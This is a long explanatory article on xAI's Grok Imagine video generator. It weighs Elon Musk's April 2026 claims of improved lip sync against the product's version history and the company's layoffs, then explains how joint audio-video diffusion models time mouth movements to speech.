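# The April 2026 Grok Imagine video model and its improved lip sync

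## The April 2026 announcement and what Grok Imagine is

Grok Imagine is a program that makes pictures and short videos with sound from a written description or an existing image. xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops it. In April 2026 Musk promoted an upgraded video model for the program, with claimed improvements in sound and in lip sync, which is how well mouth movements match speech. His posts about the tool that month drew millions of views.

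It is hard to tell which post was the actual announcement. Musk posts about Grok Imagine often, sometimes with only its name and a clip, and neither of the two best-documented posts from early April is a full match. The 3 April post contains a claim about better speech, but it refers to a model that xAI had not finished training. The 9 April post has a talking video and more than two million views, but no claims.

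### The posts of 3 and 9 April

The first post went up late on a Thursday evening in the United States, already Friday 3 April GMT. According to Basenor's *xAI Imagine 2.0* (2026), Musk wrote that Imagine 2.0 needed a few more weeks of training and would bring major upgrades in speech, audio and the consistency of faces and details. Small improvements were already going out frequently. A "Pro" mode with 1080p images and video was promised in another post that day for later in April; the February release produced 720p video. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and runs a news blog, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence, but it lists the time of each post to the second. It also warned readers that Musk's timelines and superlatives are "historically optimistic".

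Six days later, at 7:01 a.m. GMT on Thursday 9 April, Musk posted a ten-second video. The fullest description is in International Business Times Australia's *(VIDEO) Elon Musk Posts Grok Imagine Video* (2026). An AI likeness of Musk, wearing a yukata (a light Japanese robe) and a headband with national flags on it, stares into a phone and gestures. A voice-over says "It's Elon Musk", followed by the line "This is my dog!" The scene cuts to Musk beside a Shiba Inu in round glasses. "Look at this guy, isn't he cool?" Musk asks, and lifts the dog. English subtitles accompany the speech. The video had more than 2.2 million views some hours after it was posted, and the outlet also mentioned a projected 10 million by the end of the day.

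This clip may not show the new lip sync. Musk posted it without a caption, and the only link to Grok Imagine is his previous post, from a few minutes earlier, which carried the credit "Generated with @Grok Imagine". It's reasonable to infer that Grok Imagine made this clip too, but the version is unknown. If Imagine 2.0 was still weeks away on 3 April, a clip from 9 April could have come from the old model, an early copy of the new one, or something in between.

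International Business Times Australia gives Musk's lines in English, but it also quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "I never thought I'd see Elon Musk speaking Japanese!" That quote and the clip's English subtitles suggest that the speech is Japanese. Most of Musk's audience would then have been reading subtitles while hearing a language they don't know well, which would make badly timed lip movements very hard to notice. At least one of the lines was also a voice-over, so there may have been no visible mouth to match.

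The same story does credit Grok Imagine with "accurate lip sync", but this is weak evidence for a technical claim. The phrase appears in a sentence about general praise for the tool, which doesn't name anyone who gave that praise, and the sentence before it dates Grok Imagine's launch to early 2026, about half a year too late.

The 3 April promise included a version number, but neither Basenor's account of it nor the report on the 9 April clip mentions Musk or xAI providing a test score, a side-by-side comparison with the older model, or a technical paper. Neither source gives the prompt for the 9 April clip or says how many attempts failed before it, whether someone edited it afterwards, or whether the subtitles were added by hand. Without the number of failed attempts, one good clip doesn't show how often the model produces good results.

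The missing baseline matters more than usual because xAI and Musk made similar claims before and after the April promise. In January 2026 Musk shared a user's post about ten-second videos with better sound, as Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026) reported. In February xAI advertised "dramatically better audio" for version 1.0. In its 16 June release note, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), xAI wrote, "Speech is clearer and better synced." The note is still advertising, but it names a product that people could use that day and identifies the previous model as the baseline. In April, "much better" could have meant better than the previous month's model or better than the previous summer's.

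### What a view on X counts

X has long counted a view whenever a logged-in user has a post on screen, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile. The user doesn't have to follow the author, press anything or watch to the end. Repeat views by the same person count, as do the author's own. X has kept a separate, stricter measure for video, which requires two seconds of play with at least half of the player visible. Two seconds is only a fifth of a ten-second clip, and the measure includes people watching with the sound off, who can't judge lip sync.

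The post's 2.2 million views mainly reflect Musk's reach. He had more than 200 million followers, and 2.2 million is about one percent of that. The post received some 13,000 likes in the first few hours, roughly 0.6 percent of the views. His 3 April promise of Imagine 2.0 collected 1.09 million views, though nobody outside xAI could use the model yet, and his post about the Pro mode reached nearly 1.8 million within hours. Since Musk can get over a million views for an unreleased feature, such a count is very little evidence of how well a feature works.

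The timing and subject of the 9 April clip also helped. It appeared one day after Shiba Inu Day, which Japanese fans of the breed celebrate on 8 April because the numbers four and eight sound like "shi" and "ba". A Shiba Inu is also the mascot of Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency with a large following on X. The replies that International Business Times Australia describes are mostly about the robe, the dog and the price of tokens. Some users praised the tool's speed and quality in general terms, a handful called the video low-effort, and none of the quoted replies is about the mouth.

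X belongs to xAI, so the company whose product the clip advertises also controls the count and decides which posts the feed shows people. This is no reason to think the count is false, but it is a reason not to treat it as an independent assessment.

### What Grok Imagine does and where people use it

Video generators of this kind work in two main ways. In text-to-video, the user writes a prompt ("a man in a yukata shows his dog to the camera") and the model generates everything, including the face. In image-to-video, the user supplies a still picture with the prompt, and the model animates it. To make the person in a still picture talk, the model has to move a mouth that the viewer may know well and keep it looking like that person's. Musk's clip may have started from a photograph, since it shows a real, recognisable man, though a model trained on thousands of pictures of him could probably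 produce a likeness from his name alone.

Grok Imagine 1.0, the February version, turns text, optionally with images or video, into clips of up to ten seconds that can include dialogue, sound effects and music, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. People can use it through X and through the Grok chatbot on the web and in phone apps. Developers can pay to build it into their own software through an API.

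Basenor's *Grok Imagine* (2026), a guide from May, lists the dates and prices. Paying subscribers with iPhones got the tool in late July 2025 and Android users in August. The API opened on 28 January 2026. According to xAI, a ten-second clip at 720p with sound took around 17 seconds to generate. Through the API it cost seven cents per second of video, or 70 cents for the clip. At that price, users can afford to try a line of dialogue ten times and keep the best take, and many presumably do.

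Reports about free access conflict. According to the Basenor guide, it ended on 9 January 2026, when xAI restricted image generation after a scandal over sexual deepfakes. But that restriction applied to images that users requested by replying to Grok on X, and the separate Grok app and website stayed free at that point.

Grok Imagine was heavily used well before April. When version 1.0 came out, xAI said the tool had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, a figure TechSpot (2026) repeated. That is about 480 videos every second. If even a small share of them showed people talking, xAI had many chances to see lip sync errors and to hear complaints from users.

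### Lip sync, phonemes and visemes

In lip sync, the mouth has to move at the moment of the sound and take a shape that could produce it. Speech researchers call a unit of speech sound a phoneme, and the visible mouth shape that goes with it a viseme.

The word "bump" has four phonemes: b, a short u, m and p. A speaker presses the lips together for the b, parts them for the vowel, then closes them for the m and keeps them closed until the p releases the air. A listener hears four different sounds but sees only closed lips, an open mouth, and closed lips again, because b, m and p share one viseme. These three sounds differ in whether the vocal cords vibrate and whether air escapes through the nose, which a viewer can't see. A lip-reader therefore can't tell "bump" from "pump" without help from the rest of the sentence.

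Because some phonemes share a viseme, a video model can draw the same mouth for a b and a p. English has about forty phonemes and perhaps ten to twenty visemes, depending on who sorts them. But sounds made with closed lips must be timed precisely. Nobody can say a b with an open mouth, and viewers know this even if they have never thought about it. The closure often lasts less than a tenth of a second, or about two frames at 24 frames per second, a common rate for film, so a model that closes the lips three frames late misses it entirely.

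Errors in other sounds are much harder to see. The tongue makes k and g at the back of the mouth, which is almost invisible on camera. Some sentences are therefore harder tests of lip sync than others, and a demonstration can be easy by accident. "Look at this guy, isn't he cool?", the longest line in the 9 April clip according to the English report, contains no b, m or p. If Musk's likeness spoke it in Japanese, the sounds were different, and someone who knows the language would have to check them one by one. A sentence with many b, m and p sounds, such as "Bob bumped my mum's pram", would have been a better test of the model.

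### Who owns xAI

Press reports name several different owners for Grok Imagine because xAI, the company behind it, has changed hands and names so often. Musk founded xAI in March 2023. In March 2025 it bought Hotshot, an AI video start-up, and later that month X Corp., the owner of X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, the same day that xAI announced Grok Imagine 1.0. At the time of the April posts, xAI was a SpaceX subsidiary that still used its original name. It became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October.

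Guodong Zhang, a co-founder of xAI who led the Imagine group, left in early March, about a month before Musk promised the upgrade.

### Why the upgrade came when it did

OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker that Musk co-founded and later fell out with, announced in the last full week of March 2026 that it would discontinue its video generator, Sora. The reasons appear to have been mostly financial. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), a paper by an investment firm, repeats reports that the Sora app used $15 million of computing a day and had earned $1.4 million in total from in-app sales. These figures are second-hand, and the daily cost in particular may be off by a lot, but taken at face value, the app's entire revenue would have paid for a little over two hours of running it. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Teases 'Big' Update For Grok Imagine* added that OpenAI stood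 to lose a $1 billion investment from Disney as a result.

Musk responded at once, writing "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic" and "We are doubling down." Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reported the remarks on 25 March and interpreted them as an attempt to take advantage of the opening OpenAI had left. Musk shared a series of Grok videos the same day.

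Speech doesn't seem to have been the main focus at that stage. The Free Press Journal listed synchronised sound and lip sync among the things Grok Imagine could already do, and expected the next update to follow instructions better and improve image quality. Speech and audio became the focus nine days later, in the post about Imagine 2.0. The company may have found a weak spot and been training to fix it, or it may have wanted to keep people talking about its product after losing a large competitor. Both explanations fit the order of events equally well, and the posts don't show which is right.

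The commitment to video was short-lived. After the October renaming, SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

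## Which version was announced, and what came before and after it

xAI's public records show no announcement of a numbered video model in April 2026. Version 1.0 came out on 2 February and a preview of version 1.5 on 3 June. The talking clip Musk posted on 9 April was most likely made with version 1.0, perhaps with later, unnumbered improvements. The better speech he promised on 3 April probably came out in June as part of version 1.5, though this is less certain.

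### The versions in order

The first public version, in the summer of 2025, made six-second clips, according to Noqta's *xAI's Grok Imagine Hits 1.2 Billion Videos in a Month* (2026). Basenor's *Grok Imagine Now Generates Videos* (2026) gives their resolution as 480p. On 6 October 2025 Musk announced version 0.9. The trade site Influencer Marketing Hub (2025) reported that the previous version was 0.1, so the version numbers don't show how many models there were. It described the engine behind 0.9 as optimised for speed and for synchronising sound. IBTimes UK gave the time for a standard video as five seconds and the free allowance as ten credits a day.

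| Date | Version or change | Clip length | Resolution | Sound | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | First release | 6 s | 480p | Unclear | Paying iPhone users, then Android |
| 6 October 2025 | 0.9 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, synchronised | Limited free use, more for subscribers |
| 22 January 2026 | Update without a number | 10 s | Unclear | "Much better audio" | Some app users |
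| 28 January 2026 | First video model for developers | Up to 15 s | 720p | Yes | Developers |
| 2 February 2026 | 1.0 | Up to 10 s in the apps | 720p | Dialogue, effects, music | Users of X and Grok |
| Early March 2026 | "Extend from Frame" | Up to 15 s in joined parts | 720p | Yes, but it could drift at the joins | Subscribers |
| 3 April 2026 | Quality mode | Images only | – | – | Web and mobile users |
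| Promised 3 April 2026 | Pro mode | Unclear | 1080p | Unclear | Due later in April; no release note |
| Promised 3 April 2026 | Imagine 2.0 | Unclear | Unclear | Major upgrades to speech and audio | Due in weeks; no known video model of that name |
| 20 April 2026 | Better extensions | Up to 15 s in joined parts | 720p | More consistent across joins | Subscribers |
| 3 June 2026 | 1.5 preview, image-to-video only | At least 12 s | Up to 720p | Yes | Developers |
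| 16 June 2026 | 1.5 and 1.5 Fast | At least 10 s for 1.5 | 720p | "Clearer and better synced" speech | Developers (1.5), web and app users (Fast) |
| 31 July 2026 | 1.5 gains text-to-video | Unclear | 1080p | Optional preset voices in one mode | Developers |
| 5 September 2026 | 1.5 agent, using Image 2.0 | Several shots | Unclear | Unclear | Web, iPhone and Android users |

The clip lengths given for 1.5 come from sample requests, so the maximum may be longer. Cloudflare's developer page, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, has a sample request for a twelve-second clip, and xAI's own sample for the June release is for a ten-second clip. The 15-second limit for developers in early 2026 comes from *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

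### What xAI claimed for 1.0

In its launch notice of 28 January, *Grok Imagine API* (2026), xAI called Grok Imagine its "most powerful video-audio generative model yet" and said its sound and picture matched those of the best competitors. Five days later, it advertised version 1.0 to ordinary users as having "dramatically better audio". Business Today added that the model generates its own audio and synchronises it automatically.

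xAI posted two clips of expressive, talking characters to show off the improvement. TechSpot (2026) watched them and concluded that lip sync "remains a challenge for generative AI". It didn't describe the faults, so the mouths may have been late, early or simply the wrong shape. But a company presumably chooses its better results for a launch, and a fault that a journalist can see there is probably common in everyday use.

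The picture had problems too. Oliver Campbell, who works at the games company Capcom, put a cartoon character into a fast realistic scene and found the result "very messy at 10 seconds", the full length of a clip. Musk's promise of 3 April was therefore aimed at faults that users and reporters had noticed.

### What xAI claimed for 1.5

xAI's notice of 3 June, *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026), describes a model that takes one still image and a prompt, and animates the image while keeping its detail and lighting. Users can describe the camera movement, the pacing and the "sound design". The notice doesn't mention speech or lip sync, which is a little surprising if better speech was the main purpose of the new model.

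At the general release on 16 June, xAI said speech was clearer and better synced than in the previous model. It also said the model generates dialogue, background sound and sound effects together in a single pass. The company gave no measurement of lip sync and didn't say how much the speech had improved or in which languages.

xAI's only precise claim was that a six-second clip at 720p took about 25 seconds to generate, down from more than 40. xAI called this almost double the speed, although 40 divided by 25 is 1.6. These times apply to 1.5 Fast, the variant in the apps, while developers got the standard 1.5. xAI didn't say whether the two are equally good at speech, so lip sync tests in the phone app and through the API may give different results.

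These times don't fit well with an older figure from xAI of about 17 seconds for a ten-second clip at 720p, or 1.7 seconds of work per second of video. The June figures come to more than 6.7 seconds per second of video for the previous model and around 4.2 for the supposedly faster new one. Perhaps the older figure covers only computing time, while the June figures include waiting in a busy app. Or perhaps xAI had replaced February's 1.0 with a slower, better model by June, and this was the "previous model". xAI never named the previous model, so these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

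xAI added text-to-video and 1080p to version 1.5 after its release, according to an entry dated 31 July in its *Release Notes* (2026). When a user supplies only text, the system first generates a still image and then animates it. The update also let developers supply reference images and choose a preset voice to go with them.

On 5 September xAI brought a 1.5 "agent" to the web and phone apps. The agent is a program that plans a video and uses other models to make the parts. One of these is Image 2.0, a newer image model, which probably draws the stills that 1.5 animates. xAI promised higher quality, better storytelling and smoother transitions between shots. Basenor's *Grok Launches 'Imagine Agent Mode' Beta* (2026) reported that Musk had already opened an early test of an agent mode in the spring.

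### How to match a post to a model

The best way to find the model behind one of Musk's posts is to check what xAI changed around the same date. Changes can appear on the company's news pages, in its developer release notes, in the model names developers use in their code, and in the apps themselves, though each of these sources can be misleading.

The known news pages about Imagine from the first half of 2026 are dated 28 January, 6 May, 3 June and 16 June. The May notice, xAI's *Grok Imagine Quality Mode API* (2026), covers only image generation and editing.

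The release notes for April contain four entries, none of them about video models:

- a service that turns speech into text (15 April)
- Grok Voice 1.0, for spoken conversation (23 April)
- expiry dates for uploaded files (28 April)
- a display of what each request costs (30 April)

The first two were not improvements to talking videos. Basenor's *Grok Can Now Make Video Stories* (2026) reports that Musk also promoted a "voice mode" on 1 April. This mode lets people speak their requests instead of typing them and is unrelated to the voices in the finished clip.

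This gap in April is weak evidence, because the same notes omit three launches that certainly happened: the Quality mode API of 6 May, the 1.5 preview of 3 June and the general release of 16 June. xAI could have left out a fourth. The company also edits old entries. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to software documentation, recorded in early August that xAI had added a detail about text-to-video to its entry on 1.5. An entry from December 2024 now uses the company's latest name, SpaceXSI.

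Model names are more useful, because developers must put a model's exact name in each request, so a new model for them normally needs a new name. The first video model was `grok-imagine-video`, and the June preview was `grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview`. xAI dropped "preview" from the name in mid-June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), and on 1 August Tech Dev Notes found that xAI had switched its examples from the original name to the 1.5 name. No other video model name is known from between January and June.

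But xAI can put a different model behind an old name. Since 2 November 2026, programs that request `grok-imagine-image-quality` have received pictures from Image 2.0 at a low quality setting, with no changes needed from their owners. xAI announced that switch two months ahead. If it had done the same to `grok-imagine-video` in April without announcing it, the name would have stayed the same.

Features can also reach the apps before xAI gives them a version number. Business Today reported that the user whose post Musk shared on 22 January wrote that the full rollout of ten-second videos was still to come. Eleven days later, xAI presented ten-second videos and better audio as features of version 1.0, so some people had already been using at least part of 1.0 by then.

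### Three explanations for the April claim

Two of the April announcements can be ruled out. The first, Quality mode, went live on 3 April, but it was for images. In the announcement, xAI (2026) credited the mode to its "most advanced image generation model", and Musk described it as a choice between speed and quality for images. The announcement had 4.8 million views when someone saved a copy, more than twice the early count for the talking clip. Quality mode may have been the "epic" release mentioned in Musk's March post, since The Free Press Journal expected that release to bring better images.

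The promised Pro mode was meant to raise resolution, which wouldn't improve lip sync. On 17 April, RCTV (2026) still expected it in late April. The release notes have no entry for it, and the June preview of 1.5 was limited to 720p. Developers didn't get 1080p video from 1.5 until 31 July, almost four months after the promise, though Pro mode may have reached some subscribers earlier.

That leaves the promise of better speech and the clip of 9 April, and there are three plausible explanations for them.

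The April release was an update to version 1.0 and did not get a new number. Frequent small improvements, like those Basenor reported on 3 April, were normal for this product. In December 2025, Elon Musk called Grok Imagine "radically better now" without naming a version, according to LatestLY's *‘Grok Imagine Radically Better Now’* (2025). He announced further improvements on 5 March, according to Basenor's *Grok Video & Grok Imagine Get Major Upgrades* (2026).

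From 20 April, according to Basenor's *Grok Video Extensions Get Smarter* (2026), Grok used the original prompt and clip when extending a video, so that the audio continued in the same style. The change came eleven days after Musk's clip and concerned the joins between clips, so it can't explain the mouth movements in a ten-second video. But it shows that xAI changed how its videos sound that month without giving the change a version number.

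**An early form of 1.5.** The 1.5 preview appeared on 30 or 31 May, according to Build Fast with AI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Review 2026* (2026), and soon led a public ranking. The release came about eight weeks after Musk's promise of 3 April, a normal delay for him. xAI then advertised both promised improvements, faithful detail on 3 June and clearer speech on 16 June.

The match in subject matter is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every new video model, including version 1.0, comes with claims about sharper pictures and better sound. The version number also doesn't match, since Musk had promised 2.0.

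The clip of 9 April could have come from a partly trained copy of this model. Developers routinely save and test copies during training, and Musk could surely have got access to one. The January update is a precedent for new features appearing early, but the gap then was eleven days, compared with more than seven weeks here, and nothing in the clip requires a model newer than 1.0.

No video model named "Imagine 2.0" is known, though a separate model would be the simplest explanation for the name. By late August the number had appeared on an image model, but the video agent that xAI launched a week later was still called 1.5. The review by Build Fast with AI also compares 1.5 directly with 1.0, with no version between them. xAI could have trained a third video model and abandoned it, but the name is the only sign of one. More likely, Musk used "2.0" in April for the next version of the whole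 product, and xAI later numbered its image and video models separately.

The evidence favours a combination of the first two explanations. The model people could use in April was 1.0 with small changes, and the promised one was probably 1.5 under a provisional name. A statement from xAI could easily disprove this, and the origin of the 9 April clip is the weakest part of the explanation. Lip sync tests of 1.5 from June onwards therefore probably measure what Musk promised, but they may have little to do with the clip people watched in April.

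### The November cuts and the product since

The Information, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that around 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, were laid off within about a week in November 2026. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the company had cut a whole multimodal team of about 70. A multimodal team works on models that handle pictures and sound as well as text, so the two reports may well describe the same layoffs but define the team differently. If the whole team left, rather than most of it, newcomers would have to maintain the video model without help from anyone who knows it.

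The announcement came with little public warning. Only weeks earlier, Musk had shared the first episode of an Odyssey series made with Grok Imagine, with more episodes planned, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克分享AI版《奥德赛》首集，AI视频常见问题集中显现* (环球网, 2026).

The developer release notes are the main public source on upkeep since then. A copy from 24 November has no entries about images or video after 2 November, when xAI retired the older image model. By then, the company had replaced "Imagine" with "image & video" in several headings, though the models kept their names. It may be dropping the brand, or it may only have wanted clearer headings.

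The notes contain no announcement that the video model will be retired. xAI gave developers two months' notice before retiring the image model and would probably do the same for video. But there was no sign of a successor to 1.5. The last entry about a change to the video model itself is dated 31 July, more than three months before the layoffs, so work on it may have slowed well before the team was cut. Work on speech continued elsewhere in the company, which released Grok Voice 3.0 for spoken conversation on 14 October.

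## How a video model matches lips to speech

xAI has not published a technical description of Grok Imagine, so its exact method is unknown. Other research groups have described their own talking-video models in detail, and most of these start with random noise and turn it into picture and sound a little at a time. Lip sync depends on how picture and sound exchange information along the way, and on how precisely the model can place a mouth movement in time.

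### From a written line to a finished clip

A user might ask for a clip of a man who holds up a dog and says, "Pick up the puppy." A text encoder, usually a language model, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the video model can use. Spelling is a poor guide to mouth shapes, since a speaker closes the lips for the p in "puppy" but not for the p in "phone". *MM-Sonate* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts the spoken line into phonemes before generation starts. The model, from the Chinese company behind the Kling video generator, receives the phonemes along with a description of the scene.

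A ten-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second has about 221 million pixels, far too many for a model to handle directly. Video models instead work with a compressed form of the clip, called latents. Ethan He, who worked on Grok Imagine and before that on Nvidia's Cosmos video model, explained the usual approach in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Video Agent models are next*. One common type of compressor shrinks a video eightfold in width, eightfold in height and fourfold in time. That leaves 864,000 positions in this clip, each with a list of perhaps 16 numbers. Since every pixel has three colour values, the compressed clip contains about 1/48 as many numbers as the original.

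A second compressor does the same for sound, usually starting from a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. Sound takes up much less room than pictures. *JoVA* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audio latents in its model amount to less than one percent of the video latents.

These compressors need a real clip to compress, so they are mainly useful in training. When a user asks for a new video, no clip exists, so the model starts with random numbers in the latent form. If the user also supplies a still image, the compressor encodes it as a guide.

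Many current models learn to turn noise into a clip through flow matching. During training, a program mixes the latents of a real clip with random noise, and the network has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, has this form in JoVA:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,x_1,C}\,\lVert v_\theta(t,C,x_t)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$$

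- $x_1$ stands for the latents of the real clip, and $x_0$ for random noise of the same size.
- $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the real clip in the mixture, and $x_t$ is the mixture.
- $C$ stands for the conditions, such as the encoded prompt.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights that training can adjust.
- $x_1-x_0$ is the correct answer, the straight line from the noise to the clip. Researchers call it the velocity.
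- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ means squaring the error in each number and adding up the results.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many clips, noise samples, conditions and values of $t$.

Suppose the real value is a single number, 3, the noise is −1, and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the correct velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. A network that predicts a velocity of 3 has a loss of 1. If it predicts 4, the program can start at 0, follow that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the way, and arrive at 3.

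To generate the puppy clip, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the velocity, moves the latents a short way in that direction and repeats. Qiang and colleagues use 20 steps of 0.05 each. One large step would work badly because the starting noise is compatible with a huge number of clips, and the safest prediction is their average, which looks blurry. As the noise clears, fewer clips remain possible and the predictions get sharper. Finally, one decoder turns the video latents into frames, and another turns the audio latents into sound.

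Mouth timing appears early in this process. *Lip Forcing* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that redraws the mouth in an existing video to match new speech. A single step gave roughly the right face and mouth timing, but the precise mouth shapes took more steps. The paper also tested guidance, which runs the network with and without its inputs and exaggerates the difference. On ten clips, guidance improved lip sync mainly between about the 20th and 40th of 50 steps, and it made the mouth look less like the original person's.

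Generating video in fewer steps saves a lot of time but can make lip sync worse. Cho and colleagues used a technique called step distillation to train a two-step copy of their 50-step model. The copy was almost 40 times as fast, but it scored 7.59 on SyncNet confidence, an automatic measure of lip sync in which higher is better, compared with 8.98 for the original.

### Why a "p" is hard to time

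At 24 frames per second, each frame lasts 41.7 milliseconds. If the compressor combines four frames into one step, that step covers about 167 milliseconds. The lips close for about two frames to make a p sound, which is about half of that step.

The closure can still survive compression, because the compressor learns to reproduce all four frames from the numbers it stores. But those numbers have to encode a mouth that opens, shuts and opens again. A two-frame closure can fall at the beginning, middle or end of a step, or run into the next. If the generator gets the numbers slightly wrong, the lips may close a frame late or never quite meet.

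Compressing each frame separately would avoid this problem, but as He pointed out, it would make the sequence of latents four times as long. The computation needed for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the parts of a clip to each other, grows with the square of the sequence length, so attention would take about 16 times as much computation.

In attention, each latent gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares one latent's query with every key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A latent that covers the man's mouth can then take in information from the latent that contains the sound of the p. On its own, attention doesn't account for order, so a p at the beginning of the sentence would get the same weight as one at the end.

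Position codes solve this. The common rotary type turns each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. When the network compares a query with a key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, which reflects how far apart their positions are.

The position codes for video and audio also need to measure time on the same scale. With fourfold compression, the video has six latent steps per second. Suppose the audio has 30. If both codes counted steps, the sixth video step and the sixth audio step would have the same angle, even though the video step comes near the end of the first second and the audio step comes within the first fifth of a second. Advancing the video code five times as far with each step fixes the mismatch. JoVA uses time-aligned codes of this kind, which Huang and colleagues took from MMAudio, an earlier model that adds sound to silent video.

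With these codes, the network can easily find the five audio steps that belong to a video step. It still has to learn from examples which of the four frames the lips should close in.

### Making sound and picture separately or together

A cascaded system makes either the sound or the picture first, then fits the other to it. Many talking-head programs start with a recording or a synthetic voice and animate a face to match. Other cascaded systems add sound to a silent video.

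When the speech is finished before the video is made, the length of the clip and the timing of every sound are already fixed, and the user can check the voice before paying for any video. The video model can also use upcoming sounds to shape the mouth, which matters because people start to round their lips for the "oo" in "soon" while they are still saying the "s". But the model can't correct the speech it receives. If the voice sounds furious and the prompt describes a relaxed man, the face can match only one of them.

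Joint generation produces the voice and the face in one process, so each can adapt to the other. Joint models are harder to train, however. *UniAVC* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clips with closely matching picture and sound are far scarcer than videos or recordings alone. A joint model must also determine the rhythm of the speech, and most must fit the whole line into a preset length.

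Test results don't clearly support researchers' frequent claim that joint generation gives better lip sync. On the test that Huang and colleagues built for their joint model, JoVA, it had a SyncNet confidence of 6.70. Wan-S2V, which animates a person from existing speech, scored 6.43, and Ovi, another joint model, scored 6.41. Two more joint models scored below 2. In a separate test of video editing, JoVA scored 5.88, and a cascade of the video editor Ditto and the lip sync program Wav2Lip scored 5.85. The cascaded systems had an easier job, because they received real speech while JoVA had to generate its own. Even so, a good cascade can match lips to a given voice about as well as a good joint model.

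Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Talker-T2AV*, made a closer comparison using variants of their own model. The joint version, which generates speech and video together, scored 6.33. A version given finished speech, with access to about half a second of upcoming audio, scored 6.37. When the joint version generated its video half a second behind its sound, the score fell to 5.19 and the speech became much harder to understand. Access to upcoming audio seems to help when the speech already exists, but a model that has to generate both works better when it generates them at the same time.

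### Two networks linked by cross-attention

In LTX-2 and Ovi, two open models that generate video and audio together, one diffusion transformer handles the picture and another handles the sound. Cross-attention layers link the two. One compares queries from the video with keys from the audio and passes the matching audio information to the picture, and another does the reverse.

Pham and colleagues built their model on LTX-2.3, a newer version with links in both directions in every block. A gate on each link controls how much information gets through, depending on how noisy the sending side still is. This is sensible because partly generated speech is a poor guide to where the lips should be.

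They also remove noise from the sound sooner than from the picture. Halfway through, the video latents are still about 90 percent noise, but the audio latents are down to about 67 percent. On an editing test, this schedule scored 0.298 for synchronisation. Schedules with equal noise scored between 0.255 and 0.261, and clearing the picture first scored 0.252. The test covered all kinds of sound, so it is only indirect evidence about speech.

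They tested lip sync on Verse-Bench, a set of 600 prompts with images. Their finished model had a SyncNet confidence of 6.72, compared with 4.07 for LTX-2.3. But they had also trained the sound and picture networks further on tens of millions of separate examples, then frozen them and trained only the links between them on 670,000 paired examples. They didn't repeat the lip sync test without the new schedule, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the schedule.

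In *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal* (2026), Rahamim, Samuel and colleagues argue that the picture steers the sound more strongly than the sound steers the picture, even though attention links the two in both directions. For each audio latent, they checked which parts of the video attention linked it to in each direction. The video-to-audio links had learned sensible matches, while the audio-to-video links were weaker. If the same is true of speech, a model may partly settle the mouth movements first and fit the voice to them.

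Their remedy is an extra penalty in training that pulls the weaker connections towards the stronger ones. They fine-tuned LTX-2 and another joint model, JavisDiT++, on around 4,300 clips of everyday sounds, then measured how far apart sound and picture were on two sets of prompts:

| Test and model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2AV-Compass, LTX-2 | 0.804 | – | 0.752 |
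| T2AV-Compass, JavisDiT++ | 1.078 | – | 1.046 |
| AVGen-Bench, LTX-2 | 0.424 s | 0.421 s | 0.406 s |
| AVGen-Bench, JavisDiT++ | 0.518 s | 0.498 s | 0.438 s |

Lower scores are better. T2AV-Compass has 500 prompts and AVGen-Bench has 235. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the extra clips alone did little. UniAVGen, a joint model with a special mechanism for faces, scored 0.866 on T2AV-Compass, worse than the improved LTX-2. A rival method that does extra work during generation brought LTX-2 to 0.792.

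These gains are small relative to the uncertainty. On AVGen-Bench, LTX-2 improved by 18 milliseconds, less than half a frame, while Rahamim and colleagues give a margin of 50 milliseconds either way. To compare the two directions, they also had to rescale the connections from audio to video into a form that the network doesn't use, so part of the apparent weakness could come from the rescaling. The test measures sounds in general, such as a horse's hooves, and nobody has shown that the penalty improves lip sync.

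### One pool of latents and a penalty on the mouth

JoVA has one branch for video and one for audio, but at each attention step it pools the video latents, the audio latents and the encoded text instead of linking the branches through separate layers. A latent that covers the mouth can draw on the sound of a p, the words of the prompt and the rest of the face in a single operation. JoVA uses the attention layers of an existing video model for this, so training doesn't have to build new links from scratch.

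Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the shared pool with three kinds of cross-attention, keeping the data and model size the same. The shared pool scored 6.70 for lip sync. Two of the alternatives scored 6.51 and 6.57, and the third, which has an extra layer to adapt the information, scored only 1.59. Otherwise, the choice of link made little difference to lip sync. It affected the speech more. A speech recogniser got 19 percent of the words wrong with the shared pool and 24 to 29 percent with the others.

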